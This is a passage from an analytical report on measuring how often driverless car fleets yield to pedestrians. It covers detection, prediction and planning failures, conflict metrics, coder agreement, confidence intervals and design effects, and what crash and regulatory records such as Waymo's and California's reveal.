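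The yielding rate at the test site is correct whatever causes the failures to yield, but the cause affects how well the rate predicts the fleet's behavior elsewhere. If the cars fail to detect people, the rate could be much lower at night or beside parked vans. If they mispredict what pedestrians will do, they will fail to yield mainly to people who stand still. If the cause is a planning choice, that choice could change overnight on every car in the fleet, since they all run the same software.

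The car's log can separate these causes if it keeps the right entries:

| Cause | What the log would contain |
|---|---|
| Detection | No pedestrian at her position, or one that appears late, comes and goes, or has the wrong label |
| Prediction | A steady track of her position, with a predicted path that stays on the sidewalk |
| Planning | A predicted path across the car's lane, and a planned speed that takes the car through first |

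Each log entry needs a timestamp and the software version. The log should also record the braking commands and the car's actual deceleration, in case the car responded slowly to a command to stop. Confirming a detection failure also requires the raw camera images.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and then dragged her. This was not a yielding opportunity, because the crossing had signals and she was crossing against hers, but the case shows how much crash records can reveal. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) assembles a timeline from the investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned.

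The car had already tracked the pedestrian for about 30 seconds when she entered the crosswalk. A fifth of a second later, the software predicted that she would cross the car's lane. The car kept accelerating, from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour while she was in the lane, because the software also predicted, correctly, that she would be gone by the time the car arrived. According to the log, the car was following a plan based on these predictions, though a bystander might have thought it hadn't seen her. Koopman argues that the plan was still inconsistent with California's rule that drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk must reduce speed.

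The software also did not account for collisions between other road users, although its predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan were consistent with one nearly five seconds before the robotaxi hit her. After the Nissan struck her, the software lost track of her and then recognized her only intermittently. She entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Braking at that moment would have avoided the impact, but the software did not command braking until about half a second later. "Failure to detect" therefore describes part of the final two seconds, but not the car's earlier acceleration toward her.

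Testers can also find the cause by rerunning an encounter in simulation. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, mostly in simulation. They bypassed its perception software and gave it the true position of every road user, so detection errors could not cause collisions. It still hit the pedestrian in 79 percent of runs in which someone suddenly crossed away from a crosswalk, even though the researchers had excluded cases that no car could avoid. It hit nobody in 150 runs at a marked crosswalk. In the wider test, Autoware crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver, so these results shouldn't be taken to represent a commercial fleet.

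The same approach would work on a recorded failure to yield. The tester reruns the encounter and gives the car the pedestrian's true position. If the car now yields, the fault was in detection. If it doesn't, the tester also supplies the pedestrian's intended path. If the car then yields, the fault was in prediction, and if it still doesn't, the fault was in planning. This is harder with end-to-end systems, in which one neural network turns camera images into driving commands, because they may have no separate list of road users to correct. Testers would have to alter simulated images instead.

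An outside analyst without the logs or software can still get clues by staging crossings and changing one thing at a time. If the fleet yields less often to testers in dark clothing, detection may be the cause. If yielding depends on whether the tester leans or shifts forward, that suggests prediction, and if the fleet yields less often when another car is following closely, that suggests planning. None of these results would be proof, since clothing or posture could affect more than one part of the system.

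### What a near miss means

The thresholds for a serious conflict reflect how people react and brake, but the same time-to-collision can lead to different outcomes when software is driving. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres in front of a car doing 30 miles an hour, a time-to-collision of 1.5 seconds. A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², close to the limit on dry asphalt, hits her at about 21 miles an hour. An autonomous car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes equally hard stops three metres short. If the software fails to detect her, the car hits her at full speed.

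Automated cars may also leave small margins on purpose. Varga, Brand and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Decision-Making for Socially-Compliant Autonomous Driving*, had 25 people interact with a simulated car under three control methods. The two methods that predicted what the pedestrian would do generally completed the encounter sooner than a conservative method that did not. They also left shorter times-to-collision and distances. Some of those encounters could count as near misses by a threshold set for human drivers. How dangerous they are depends on how often the car's predictions are wrong, which a count of conflicts doesn't measure.

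Converting conflicts into expected crashes is riskier still. In an invented example, human drivers have 10,000 serious conflicts and 10 crashes at a group of crossings, or one crash per 1,000 conflicts. A fleet has 2,000 conflicts in the same number of encounters, so applying the human ratio gives two expected crashes. If the fleet's quick braking makes each conflict a tenth as likely to end in a crash, the expected number is really 0.2. If the software also fails to detect eight people who step into a vehicle's path, there will be about eight crashes, and the conflict count may not have included those encounters. The human ratio would overestimate crashes tenfold in the first case and underestimate them about fourfold in the second.

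Nobody appears to have published a tested ratio for automated vehicles. Estimating one would take data from many crashes, and a software update could make the estimate obsolete.

There is still a good case for conflict measures. The pedestrian's body, her walking speed and the grip of the tyres don't depend on who is driving. A car that passes half a second behind her leaves little margin if she stumbles, however precisely the software planned it. She may also be frightened, which matters in itself. Physical measures such as the braking needed to avoid her should therefore transfer to autonomous vehicles better than a threshold based on human reactions, and much better than a crash ratio.

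Liu and colleagues used human driving data in this more limited way, to set the boundaries between difficulty grades for their pedestrian tests. They graded each test by the braking needed to avoid a collision. A test was low-risk if the car could avoid one by braking at less than 1.96 m/s², medium-risk up to 3.78 m/s² and high-risk up to 7.06 m/s². The grades describe how demanding the situation is but don't predict how often the car will crash.

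*Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026) argues that automated trucks need measures in addition to time-to-collision and post-encroachment time, to account for their braking limits and for blocked views. For any fleet, analysts should list separately every conflict in which the vehicle didn't respond, because a conflict in which the pedestrian had to save herself is more worrying than one in which the vehicle braked promptly. Analysts can also reasonably compare conflicts before and after a software update, provided they don't convert the difference into a number of crashes.

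### Yielding too much

Researchers who study human drivers seldom have to worry about needless stops, so the yielding rate has no penalty for them. Suppose two fleets each meet 100 people who want to cross and 300 who are standing near the kerb for another reason, such as waiting for a bus. The first fleet yields to 90 of the 100 and stops for six of the 300, while the second yields to 98 and stops for 240. The second fleet has the higher yielding rate, 98 percent against 90, even though it stops needlessly for four out of five bystanders.

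The Autoware tests contain a milder form of the problem. The system's yielding rate was faultless across 150 crosswalk runs, but in 93 percent of them the car waited at least two seconds after the pedestrian had left its path before entering the crossing. Liu and colleagues treat 1.5 to 2 seconds as normal and anything longer as conservative. Combining this with their other measures, they graded 71 percent of the runs as over-cautious in this phase. The label is debatable, because conflict researchers have usually treated any interval above two seconds as ordinary, and an elderly pedestrian may welcome the extra time. Still, the law doesn't require the longer wait, since *People v. McLachlan* lets a driver go once the pedestrian is safely clear.

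Needless stops can also come from bad predictions. In another test, Autoware had a green light for a left turn but stopped in the intersection to yield to a car on the cross street, because its prediction software didn't account for that car's red light. A car that misjudged a bystander at a crosswalk in the same way would hold up traffic, but the mistake would not affect the yielding rate.

Excessive yielding may also change how people cross. Zou and colleagues describe a virtual-reality study in which the car stopped in every trial. The study's researchers suspected that this might encourage people to cross at once instead of checking first. That habit would be dangerous in front of a human driver. It could also lower the fleet's rate of yielding to pedestrians at the kerb, by turning more of its yields into forced ones.

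None of this justifies marking down a car for stopping when a pedestrian's intentions are unclear. Passing someone who wants to cross is usually the worse mistake, and the Austrian tribunal expected drivers to slow down before judging whether the pedestrian wanted to cross. The analyst should leave the yielding rate unchanged and also publish the share of bystanders for whom the car stopped and how long it waited after each pedestrian was clear. Both figures need a human baseline, since human drivers sometimes stop for bystanders too. A tester can measure the first by standing near the kerb, facing away from the road and reading a phone, at the same crossings and on the same days as the ordinary staged tests.

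## Computing the rate and comparing it with human drivers

A yielding study begins with a spreadsheet with one row per encounter, coded by someone who watched the clip. Before calculating a rate, the analyst should check whether another person would code the clips the same way.

### Checking that coders agree

Suppose two people separately code the same 100 clips.

| | Coder B: yield | Coder B: no yield | Total |
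|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: yield** | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| **Coder A: no yield** | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 85 clips, but some of that agreement could be luck. Coder A recorded a yield in 45 percent of clips and Coder B in 50 percent. If both had handed out their labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.45 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.50, or 50 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance,

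*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Risky behavior during stair descent for young adults*, a study of pedestrians on video, uses a common scale on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement. A second coder checked about a quarter of the pedestrians, and the researchers dropped any variable with a kappa below 0.41.

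Kappa can fall sharply where drivers rarely yield. Suppose two coders review 100 clips. Both record a yield in 2 clips, neither does in 90, only the first does in 4, and only the second does in the other 4. They agree on 92 percent of clips, mostly because neither recorded a yield, but kappa is only 0.29. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, recommend looking at agreement on the rare category. Each coder recorded six yields and they agreed on two, so their agreement on yields is 2 × 2 / (6 + 6), or 33 percent.

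An analyst should also compare the rates each coder would have produced alone. In the table they are 45 and 50 percent, so the choice of coder alone changes the result by five percentage points. In the example with few yields, both coders get 6 percent even though they disagree about which drivers yielded.

Low agreement usually means that the definitions are loose. Madigan, Lee and Merat (2021), in *Validating a Methodology for Understanding Pedestrian*, describe a good way to tighten them, which they used on 50 encounters at an intersection in Leeds. Two coders worked through ten clips separately, compared their answers and found they needed stricter definitions. They coded the next 20 together while writing those definitions, then coded the last 20 separately as a test. They had difficulty deciding when one phase of an encounter ended and the next began. Coders in a yielding study have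 the same difficulty deciding when a pedestrian reaches the kerb.

Madigan and colleagues accepted 70 percent agreement as a minimum, which is too low for a yes-or-no judgement of yielding. If half the clips show yields, 70 percent agreement gives a kappa of only 0.40. Coding errors also make real differences look smaller. If coders mislabel 5 percent of yields and 5 percent of non-yields, a true difference of 15 points between a fleet and human drivers shrinks to 13.5.

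Coding errors do more harm when they affect autonomous vehicles and human drivers unequally, since they can then create a difference in yielding rates that doesn't exist. Coders can see the sensors on an autonomous vehicle's roof and may judge it more or less leniently. Covering each car with a plain box in the video would help, and so would calculating agreement between coders separately for the two kinds of vehicle. Coders can settle their disagreements by discussion, but the analyst should keep the original codes.

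### The rate and its interval

If a study records *X* yields in *n* yielding opportunities, the rate *X*/*n* should come with a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would include the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated studies. The Wilson interval suits this purpose. With *p* = *X*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, it is

(*X* + *z*²/2) / (*n* + *z*²) ± [*z*√*n* / (*n* + *z*²)] × √[*p*(1 − *p*) + *z*²/(4*n*)]

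For 3 yields in 10 opportunities, the centre is 4.92/13.84, or 0.356, and the part after the ± sign is 0.248, so the interval runs from 11 to 60 percent.

Most introductory textbooks give a simpler formula, *p* ± *z*√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*], which works badly when *p* is near 0 or 1. If a fleet yielded in none of 10 opportunities, the formula gives an interval of zero to zero, which implies no uncertainty after only ten encounters. The Wilson interval for the same data runs from zero to 28 percent.

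Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the textbook formula is also erratic in less extreme cases. With 100 observations, a supposed 95 percent interval includes the true rate 95.2 percent of the time if that rate is 10.6 percent, but only 91.1 percent if it is 10.7 percent. They recommend the Wilson interval, or a close alternative, for samples of 40 or fewer. In this field, Wang and colleagues put Wilson intervals on the share of gaps that their simulated pedestrian accepted.

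If the encounters were fair opportunities to yield, three yields in 10 is evidence against the cars yielding nearly every time at that crossing. The result can't show that they were worse than human drivers, because the interval includes both the 16 percent rate from Milwaukee and the 41 percent rate from the two Wisconsin crossings recorded on video.

The sample of 10 is only an illustration, but Fowler's test in San Francisco had a similar rate over more than 20 crossings. A count of 6 in 20 would give an interval of 15 to 52 percent, which supports much the same conclusion.

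Milwaukee's 60 yields in 364 opportunities give a Wilson interval of 13 to 21 percent. The rates for single intersections are much less certain. Observers saw no yields at six intersections, including one with 34 opportunities and another with only 6. The interval runs from zero to 10 percent at the first and from zero to 39 percent at the second, so the lack of yields is strong evidence of a low yielding rate at the first but very weak evidence at the second.

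### Building a human baseline

The human baseline should come from the same crossings, hours and lane as the fleet's rate, and use the same pedestrian script. The hour matters because, as Li and colleagues found in Minnesota, drivers yield more often around noon than at other times of day. The lane matters because a car in the far lane has longer to respond after a pedestrian steps off the kerb.

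The analyst also needs to separate cars traveling alone from those near other vehicles. Li and colleagues cite research in which a driver's decision depended on whether another vehicle was close behind. A car can be counted as alone if no other vehicle is within three seconds ahead or behind in its lane and none is alongside in the next lane. The main comparison should use only these cars. Cars that lead a line, follow a car that didn't stop, or travel beside another car can have separate rates, each compared with the rate for human drivers in the same position.

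When computing the human baseline, the analyst should leave out any driver who could see an autonomous vehicle respond to the same pedestrian. If an autonomous vehicle stops and an oncoming driver then stops too, that driver may be copying it. Counting the encounter would give human drivers credit for the fleet's behaviour.

The analyst should leave speed out of the matching and keep the faster human drivers, because pedestrians have to deal with cars at their actual speeds.

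### When pooling reverses the result

Crash comparisons show why matching human and driverless miles matters. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research institute funded by American car insurers, compares about 50 million driverless miles with about 222 billion miles driven by people in the same places over the same period. Waymo's overall crash rate was 68 percent lower. But AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* lists city results ranging from 76 percent lower in Phoenix to 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small, so the overall figure depends on how many miles came from each city.

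The mix of sites can reverse which group appears to yield more often. In this invented example, most of the fleet's encounters happen at a crossing where few drivers yield, and most of the human drivers' encounters happen at one where many do.

| Crossing | Fleet | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Marked, near a school | 15 of 20 (75%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Unmarked, on a main road | 12 of 80 (15%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
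| **Both combined** | **27 of 100 (27%)** | **58 of 100 (58%)** |

The fleet yields more often than human drivers at each crossing but appears far worse overall. To correct this, the analyst can calculate how often human drivers would have yielded with the fleet's mix of crossings. With 20 percent of encounters near the school and 80 percent on the main road, their rate would be 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 10, or 22 percent, which is the fair comparison for the fleet's 27 percent.

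Differences in hour, lane or tester can produce the same reversal. Preventing the problem by recording the same number of fleet and human encounters at each crossing is simpler than correcting it later.

### How many opportunities a comparison needs

A study should be large enough to detect a difference that would matter. Suppose human drivers yield 30 percent of the time and the fleet yields 45 percent. The usual standard is an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference (the study's power), with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if there is none. The number of opportunities needed in each group is

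*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. With rates of 0.30 and 0.45, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4575 / 0.0225, or about 160 opportunities per group. Detecting a difference between rates of 0.30 and 0.35 would take nearly 1,400 per group.

Human-driven cars are much more common than fleet vehicles, so an analyst can save time by observing more of them. With three human opportunities to yield for each fleet opportunity, the study above needs about 111 fleet opportunities instead of 160.

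These figures assume that every encounter is independent. But encounters at one crossing share the same sight lines, speed limit and local habits, so another encounter there adds less information than an encounter somewhere new. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, called the design effect, for pupils taught in groups, and it works equally well for crossings:

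design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the number of observations at each site, and *ρ* is the correlation between them, from 0 if the site makes no difference to 1 if every observation at a site is the same. With 20 observations per site and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, and the study needs about 312 opportunities per group, spread over 16 crossings. With five observations per site, the design effect falls to 1.2 and 192 opportunities are enough, but the analyst has to visit 39 crossings.

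The correlation of 0.05 may be optimistic. The same source reports that most such correlations fall between 0 and 0.20, and the counts from Milwaukee's 20 intersections imply about 0.19. That gives a design effect of about 4.2, so the 364 opportunities there carry roughly as much information as 86 independent ones. The interval for Milwaukee as a whole widens from 13 to 21 percent to about 10 to 26 percent. (*Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* shows how to widen the textbook interval by the design effect. For a Wilson interval, dividing both *X* and *n* by the design effect does the same job.)

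This problem is smaller in a matched comparison, where the fleet and human drivers use the same crossings, because a difficult crossing lowers both rates and has little effect on the difference between them. The fleet's advantage may still vary from crossing to crossing. A correlation of 0.05 is a reasonable starting guess for that variation, and a small pilot study at several crossings can replace it with a measured value.

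### One software version is closer to one driver

Two hundred human drivers passing a crossing are a sample of the town's drivers, with their different habits, while 200 passes by cars running the same software are closer to one driver making 200 decisions.

One advantage of measuring autonomous vehicles is that a result for a few of them should apply to every other car with the same software and sensors. Watching one human driver, however long, would not show how other people drive.

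Repeating the same test soon stops being informative. If a tester steps out at 60 metres on a dry afternoon and the cars yield 20 times out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84 to 100 percent. But the software may have received nearly the same input each time. The result could be entirely different at 50 metres, at dusk or for someone in a wheelchair, and if the software mishandles one of those cases, every car in the fleet will too. The analyst should therefore spread the trials across different crossings, testers, distances and hours.

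The experiment by Soni and Fox has a similar structure. All 27 participants crossed in front of the same vehicle running the same control program, so the sample includes only one driver, and the results show more about how pedestrians vary than about how automated vehicles vary.

A software update in effect replaces the driver, so data collected before it accurately describe the previous version but not the cars now on the road. If a fleet yielded in 40 of 100 opportunities before an update and 80 of 100 after it, the combined rate of 60 percent describes neither version. The analyst should calculate a separate rate for each version and repeat the same staged crossings after each update, even if the company says it has fixed a fault. Hawkins (2026), in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*, reports that some of Waymo's software fixes did not resolve the problem.

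Outsiders often don't know when a company updated its software, and the company may update some cars before others. Collecting the data within two or three weeks reduces the risk of mixing versions. The analyst can also ask the company for its update dates and plot the rate by day to look for a sudden change. A change as large as the one from 40 to 80 percent would be obvious, but a change of five points would be indistinguishable from normal daily variation.

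### A short report form

San Francisco's template for driver yielding has four columns: driver yields, pedestrian yields, total interactions and close calls. Its brevity is good, but SFMTA's summary table doesn't show which encounters the observers left out or how uncertain the rate is. The form below adds both and still fits on a page. The example is invented.

The comparison covers ten similar crossings on two-lane streets with a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, filmed in ordinary traffic. At each crossing, the fleet had 20 opportunities to yield and human drivers had 20.

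| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scoring rule | Duty begins at the kerb. Slowing enough for her to cross first counts as a yield. Forced yields count as failures. Reaction time 1 second, outer limit 80 metres. |
| Software period | 1 to 21 March, one version, dates confirmed by the company |
| Fleet encounters | 450 |
| Exclusions | 230 too close to stop, 14 not alone, 6 waved on at full speed |
| Fleet yielding rate | 130 of 200, 65% (55% to 74%) |
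| Human baseline | 100 of 200, 50% (40% to 60%), same crossings, hours and lanes |
| Difference | 15 points (2 to 28) |
| Severity, fleet | No conflict 172, conflict with 2 seconds or more left 20, under 2 seconds 8 |
| Severity, human drivers | No conflict 150, conflict with 2 seconds or more left 30, under 2 seconds 20 |
| Unnecessary stops | Fleet 12 of 150 bystanders (8%), human drivers 3 of 150 (2%) |
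| Wait after she was clear | Fleet 2.5 seconds, human drivers 1 second (medians) |
| Coder agreement | 93% of clips, kappa 0.86, second coder on a quarter of clips |

The intervals include a design effect of 1.95. Without it, the fleet's interval would be 58 to 71 percent, which would overstate what ten crossings can show. The interval for the difference comes from

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √{design effect × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]}

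The interval for the difference in yielding rates stays above zero, so the fleet probably yields more often than human drivers at crossings like these, but the advantage could be anywhere from trivial to very large. A table of the difference at each crossing should accompany the form, because an average of 15 percentage points could come from a steady advantage everywhere or from a very large advantage at two crossings.

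The severity rows show the time left before a collision when someone first reacted. In this example, the fleet did better than human drivers on severity as well as on yielding rate, with 28 conflicts to their 50. The next two rows show the tradeoff, as the fleet stopped for bystanders four times as often and was slower to move off.

### How far the scoring rule moves the result

The rate of 65 percent depends on the first line of the form. The report should also publish what happened in each opportunity so that readers can apply a different rule.

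| What happened | Fleet | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Slowed before she stepped out, and stopped | 70 | 80 |
| Slowed before she stepped out, and rolled through behind her | 60 | 20 |
| Slowed only after she stepped out, with room to stop | 12 | 20 |
| Slowed only after she stepped out, without comfortable room to stop | 8 | 10 |
| Slowed but drove on while she stayed at the kerb | 10 | 10 |
| Held speed after she stepped out with room to stop | 8 | 20 |
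| Held speed while she waited at the kerb | 32 | 40 |
| **Total** | **200** | **200** |

The same footage gives very different scores under other rules.

| Rule | Fleet | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the report form | 65% | 50% | +15 |
| Only a full stop counts | 35% | 40% | −5 |
| Forced yields count as yields | 75% | 65% | +10 |
| Cars that slowed and then drove on are left out | 68% | 53% | +16 |
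| Duty begins at her first step | 95% | 86% | +9 |
| Fleet's reaction time is 0.3 seconds | 58% | Not compared | |

The same driving gives the fleet a yield rate anywhere from 35 to 95 percent, depending on how yielding is defined and which encounters are counted. If only a full stop counts as yielding, the fleet's rate falls below that of human drivers, because its cars often let the pedestrian cross by slowing early rather than stopping. Counting encounters from the pedestrian's first step into the road gives the highest rates, because it excludes everyone who waited at the kerb while a car passed. The last row adds 50 encounters in which the car was between 33.5 and 42.9 metres away, and the car yielded in 15 of them.

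The 95 percent and 35 percent figures are each accurate under their own rule, so a company could report the higher one and a critic the lower. The analyst should therefore fix the main rule in writing before anyone watches the footage, and publish the results under the other rules alongside the main result. Except under the full-stop rule, the differences in the last column vary less than the rates themselves, which is a reason to trust a matched comparison more than a fleet's rate alone.

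### The human rate or full compliance

The obvious targets for autonomous vehicles' yielding rate are the rate of human drivers at the same crossings and full compliance with the law.

Matching human drivers has some appeal as a target. A fleet that yields as often as the human drivers it replaces does not make a city's crossings worse, and other drivers already expect cars to behave that way, which lowers the risk of rear-end collisions. In August 2026, a driver in Denver ran into the back of a Waymo car that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, reports that the driver was cited for following too closely.

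One crash isn't enough to estimate how often yielding leads to a collision, but it shows that the law already assigns responsibility in such cases, here to the driver behind.

The stronger objection to using the human rate as a benchmark is that it is so low. In Milwaukee, a fleet could yield at twice the human rate and still fail to yield to two out of three pedestrians. Streetsblog SF's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes the same objection to crash comparisons. Waymo has nonetheless been making its cars drive more like people, even though its data show that the cars are much safer than human drivers, as Pixel Envy's *Waymo Data Indicates Dramatic Safety Improvements Over Human Drivers* points out. That could be sensible for merging or turning left, but at crosswalks the cars should mostly avoid driving like people.

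Full compliance is physically possible because the scoring rule excludes cars that could not have stopped. The fleet still has to recognize that someone wants to cross, which is hard while the person is standing at the kerb and much easier once they have stepped onto the crosswalk.

For the yield rate counted from the pedestrian's first step into the crossing, the target should be full compliance. California law doesn't require drivers to yield to a pedestrian who is still at the kerb, so for that rate the human baseline should be the minimum, and anything above it is an improvement for pedestrians. A fleet that yields less often than human drivers on either measure makes the crossing worse.

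By this standard, the invented fleet does well when pedestrians are waiting at the kerb but misses the target once they step into the road. It failed to yield in 8 of 150 opportunities. Even a 95 percent yielding rate would mean many failures in a large fleet, about 2,550 a day if each of Waymo's roughly 51,000 daily rides in California included one such opportunity.

No sample can prove that a fleet always yields. If the fleet yields at all *n* opportunities in a sample, the lower end of the Wilson interval is *n*/(*n* + 3.84), so it takes 73 opportunities without a failure to show a rate of at least 95 percent, and 381 to show at least 99 percent. These figures assume independent encounters, and clustering would raise them. Coders also make mistakes, so someone should review every apparent failure before the analyst counts it against the fleet, and review a sample of apparent yields just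 as closely.

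## What public records show about deployed fleets

Companies, police and regulators already publish a lot of information about driverless cars. An analyst could avoid months of filming if any of it included both how often the cars had an opportunity to yield to pedestrians and how often they yielded.

### Crash comparisons

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) explain how they calculated the 68 percent lower crash rate that IIHS announced for Waymo. Their main difficulty was that companies had to report even trivial incidents to NHTSA, while more than half of human drivers' crashes go unreported to the police.

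One analysis began with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, covering 977 incidents once duplicates were removed. It excluded incidents that happened off public roads, with a person driving, or without a real crash, which left 736. It then classified each incident, based on the account in the report, by whether a reasonable person would have told the police. The answer was yes or maybe for 159 incidents, 64 of which involved Waymo cars with no driver aboard.

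That gives Waymo 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways. The researchers used subjective judgement to set aside 308 driverless Waymo incidents, but they would have had to wrongly dismiss 139 of them for Waymo to match the human rate, which would take about 203 crashes.

The evidence on pedestrians is much more limited, because only one of the 64 crashes involved a pedestrian. The rate of pedestrian crashes for human drivers was about four times Waymo's, but the 95 percent interval for Waymo's rate runs from 97 percent lower than the human rate to 69 percent higher.

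Waymo's own safety page covers more than three times the distance, 170.7 million driverless miles through December 2025. It lists five crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 66 over the same distance, which makes the reduction 92 percent. If we treat the 66 as exact, the uncertainty in a count of five gives a range of 82 to 98 percent.

The estimate of 66 crashes for human drivers is less certain than Waymo's count of five. It equals 0.39 crashes per million miles, more than four times the human rate of 0.08 in the IIHS study, even though the IIHS rate includes pedestrian crashes without injuries. Waymo scales up the police figures because about a third of injury crashes go unreported, and it gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they change the estimate a lot. At the IIHS rate, human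 drivers would have had about 14 pedestrian crashes instead of 66, and Waymo's five would be only 65 percent fewer. On either figure, Waymo's cars seem to injure fewer pedestrians than human drivers do.

Neither source can give a yielding rate. Teoh and colleagues coded a pedestrian crash only if the pedestrian was hit, and Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its car. Both therefore omit people who waited at the kerb, jumped back, or crossed safely because a car stopped for them.

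### Few crashes and poor yielding

If Waymo's cars had one yielding opportunity every ten miles, they would have had about 17 million over the distance on its safety page. They would have failed to yield about 1.7 million times if they yielded 90 percent of the time, and nearly 12 million times if they yielded 30 percent of the time. Five injury crashes would be possible at either rate, as long as the pedestrians waited.

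A car that rarely yields to people waiting at the kerb could still have a low crash rate if it brakes within a fraction of a second for anyone who steps out. The cars in Fowler's test behaved somewhat like this, stopping more reliably when Fowler darted out than after a wait at the kerb.

Yielding can also cause a crash, as in the Denver collision that Metzger reported. Teoh and colleagues class such a crash as a rear-end collision with no pedestrian involved. They found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 percent less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, although the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. So there is little sign that Waymo's yielding leads to unusually frequent rear-end collisions.

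Federal crash reports occasionally mention a yield. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one such report from Miami Beach in July 2026. A Waymo car was yielding to a pedestrian walking along the parking lane when another driver made a U-turn and hit a cyclist, throwing the bicycle into the front of the Waymo car. The yield is on record only because of the crash that followed, and the published report omits the street names, so nobody could match the yield to a crossing.

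### California's notices of noncompliance

California police previously could not ticket an empty car for a moving violation because the law required them to give the ticket to a person, as NBC Los Angeles' *Driverless cars immune from traffic tickets in California under current laws* explains. The 2018 Cruise ticket went to the person inside the car. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees an alleged violation can issue a notice of noncompliance to the car's manufacturer.

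*Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), describes how an officer's notice of noncompliance reaches the agency. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or gives it to a company representative at the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the officer delivers it to the company's address. The company then has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer asks for priority review because the car seemed to put someone at risk of injury. The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a company that misses the deadline.

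The notice carries no set penalty, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the department may depend on the company to learn of the notice. A DMV spokesman told the Miami Herald that the department will review each incident, investigate if necessary and decide what the company has to fix. The department can ask for video of the stop and data on the car's speed, braking commands and distance from whatever was in its path. It can also demand information from companies about traffic violations or risky driving, according to Inside Global Tech.

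California's regulations let the DMV cut the number of cars a company runs, limit where and when they drive, or require a test driver on board. The DMV can also suspend or revoke a permit, and it can act immediately if the cars pose an imminent hazard.

California banned Waymo from freeways in November, after repeated incursions into freeway construction zones and an incident with highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The two recalls that Rivers described later that month concerned closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. Regulators are evidently willing to act on a pattern of bad driving, but none of the November measures concerned pedestrians at crossings.

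The DMV doesn't appear to have published a count of the notices issued so far, or of any for failing to yield. Such a count would be useful, but it couldn't be turned into a yielding rate. Roughly,

notices = opportunities × share of failures × share of failures that an officer sees and writes up

Only the number of notices would be public, and very different yielding rates can produce the same number. Suppose police issue 20 notices for failing to yield. The fleet might have had 100,000 opportunities to yield and failed in 2 percent of them, with officers writing up 1 percent of the failures. Or it might have had 10,000 opportunities and failed in 40 percent of them, with officers writing up 0.5 percent of the failures. The yielding rate is 98 percent in the first case and 60 percent in the second. A week of police enforcement at one busy crosswalk could also double the count without any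 change in how the cars drive. California's duty to yield protects people who are already crossing, so the notices probably leave out nearly everyone who waits at the kerb.

The April 2026 regulations also improved the state's crash records by requiring companies with a permit for commercial service to report crashes to the state. The earlier records had serious gaps. The Frisc found that Waymo's reports to the DMV did not include a six-car pile-up in San Francisco in January 2025 that killed a man and his dog.

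Another new reporting requirement is more relevant to yielding. According to the California State Assembly, companies must report each time a car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second. The report must include the location and the type of object that triggered the braking, so some late stops for pedestrians should appear in it. But the rule covers only cars operating under a testing permit, on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or more, which excludes Waymo's commercial service and slower streets. The reports also omit cases where a car never brakes for a pedestrian.

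### Complaints and federal investigations

San Francisco has tried to fill the gap by collecting reports itself. The Frisc reports that SFMTA counted 877 incidents involving driverless cars in 2023, using many reports from social media and others from city employees and residents. The monthly count peaked at 200 in August and fell to 10 in November, after Cruise lost its permit. Julia Friedlander, who manages the agency's policy on automated driving, thought Waymo might have been driving better than Cruise, but added that no city, state or federal agency received the data needed to judge.

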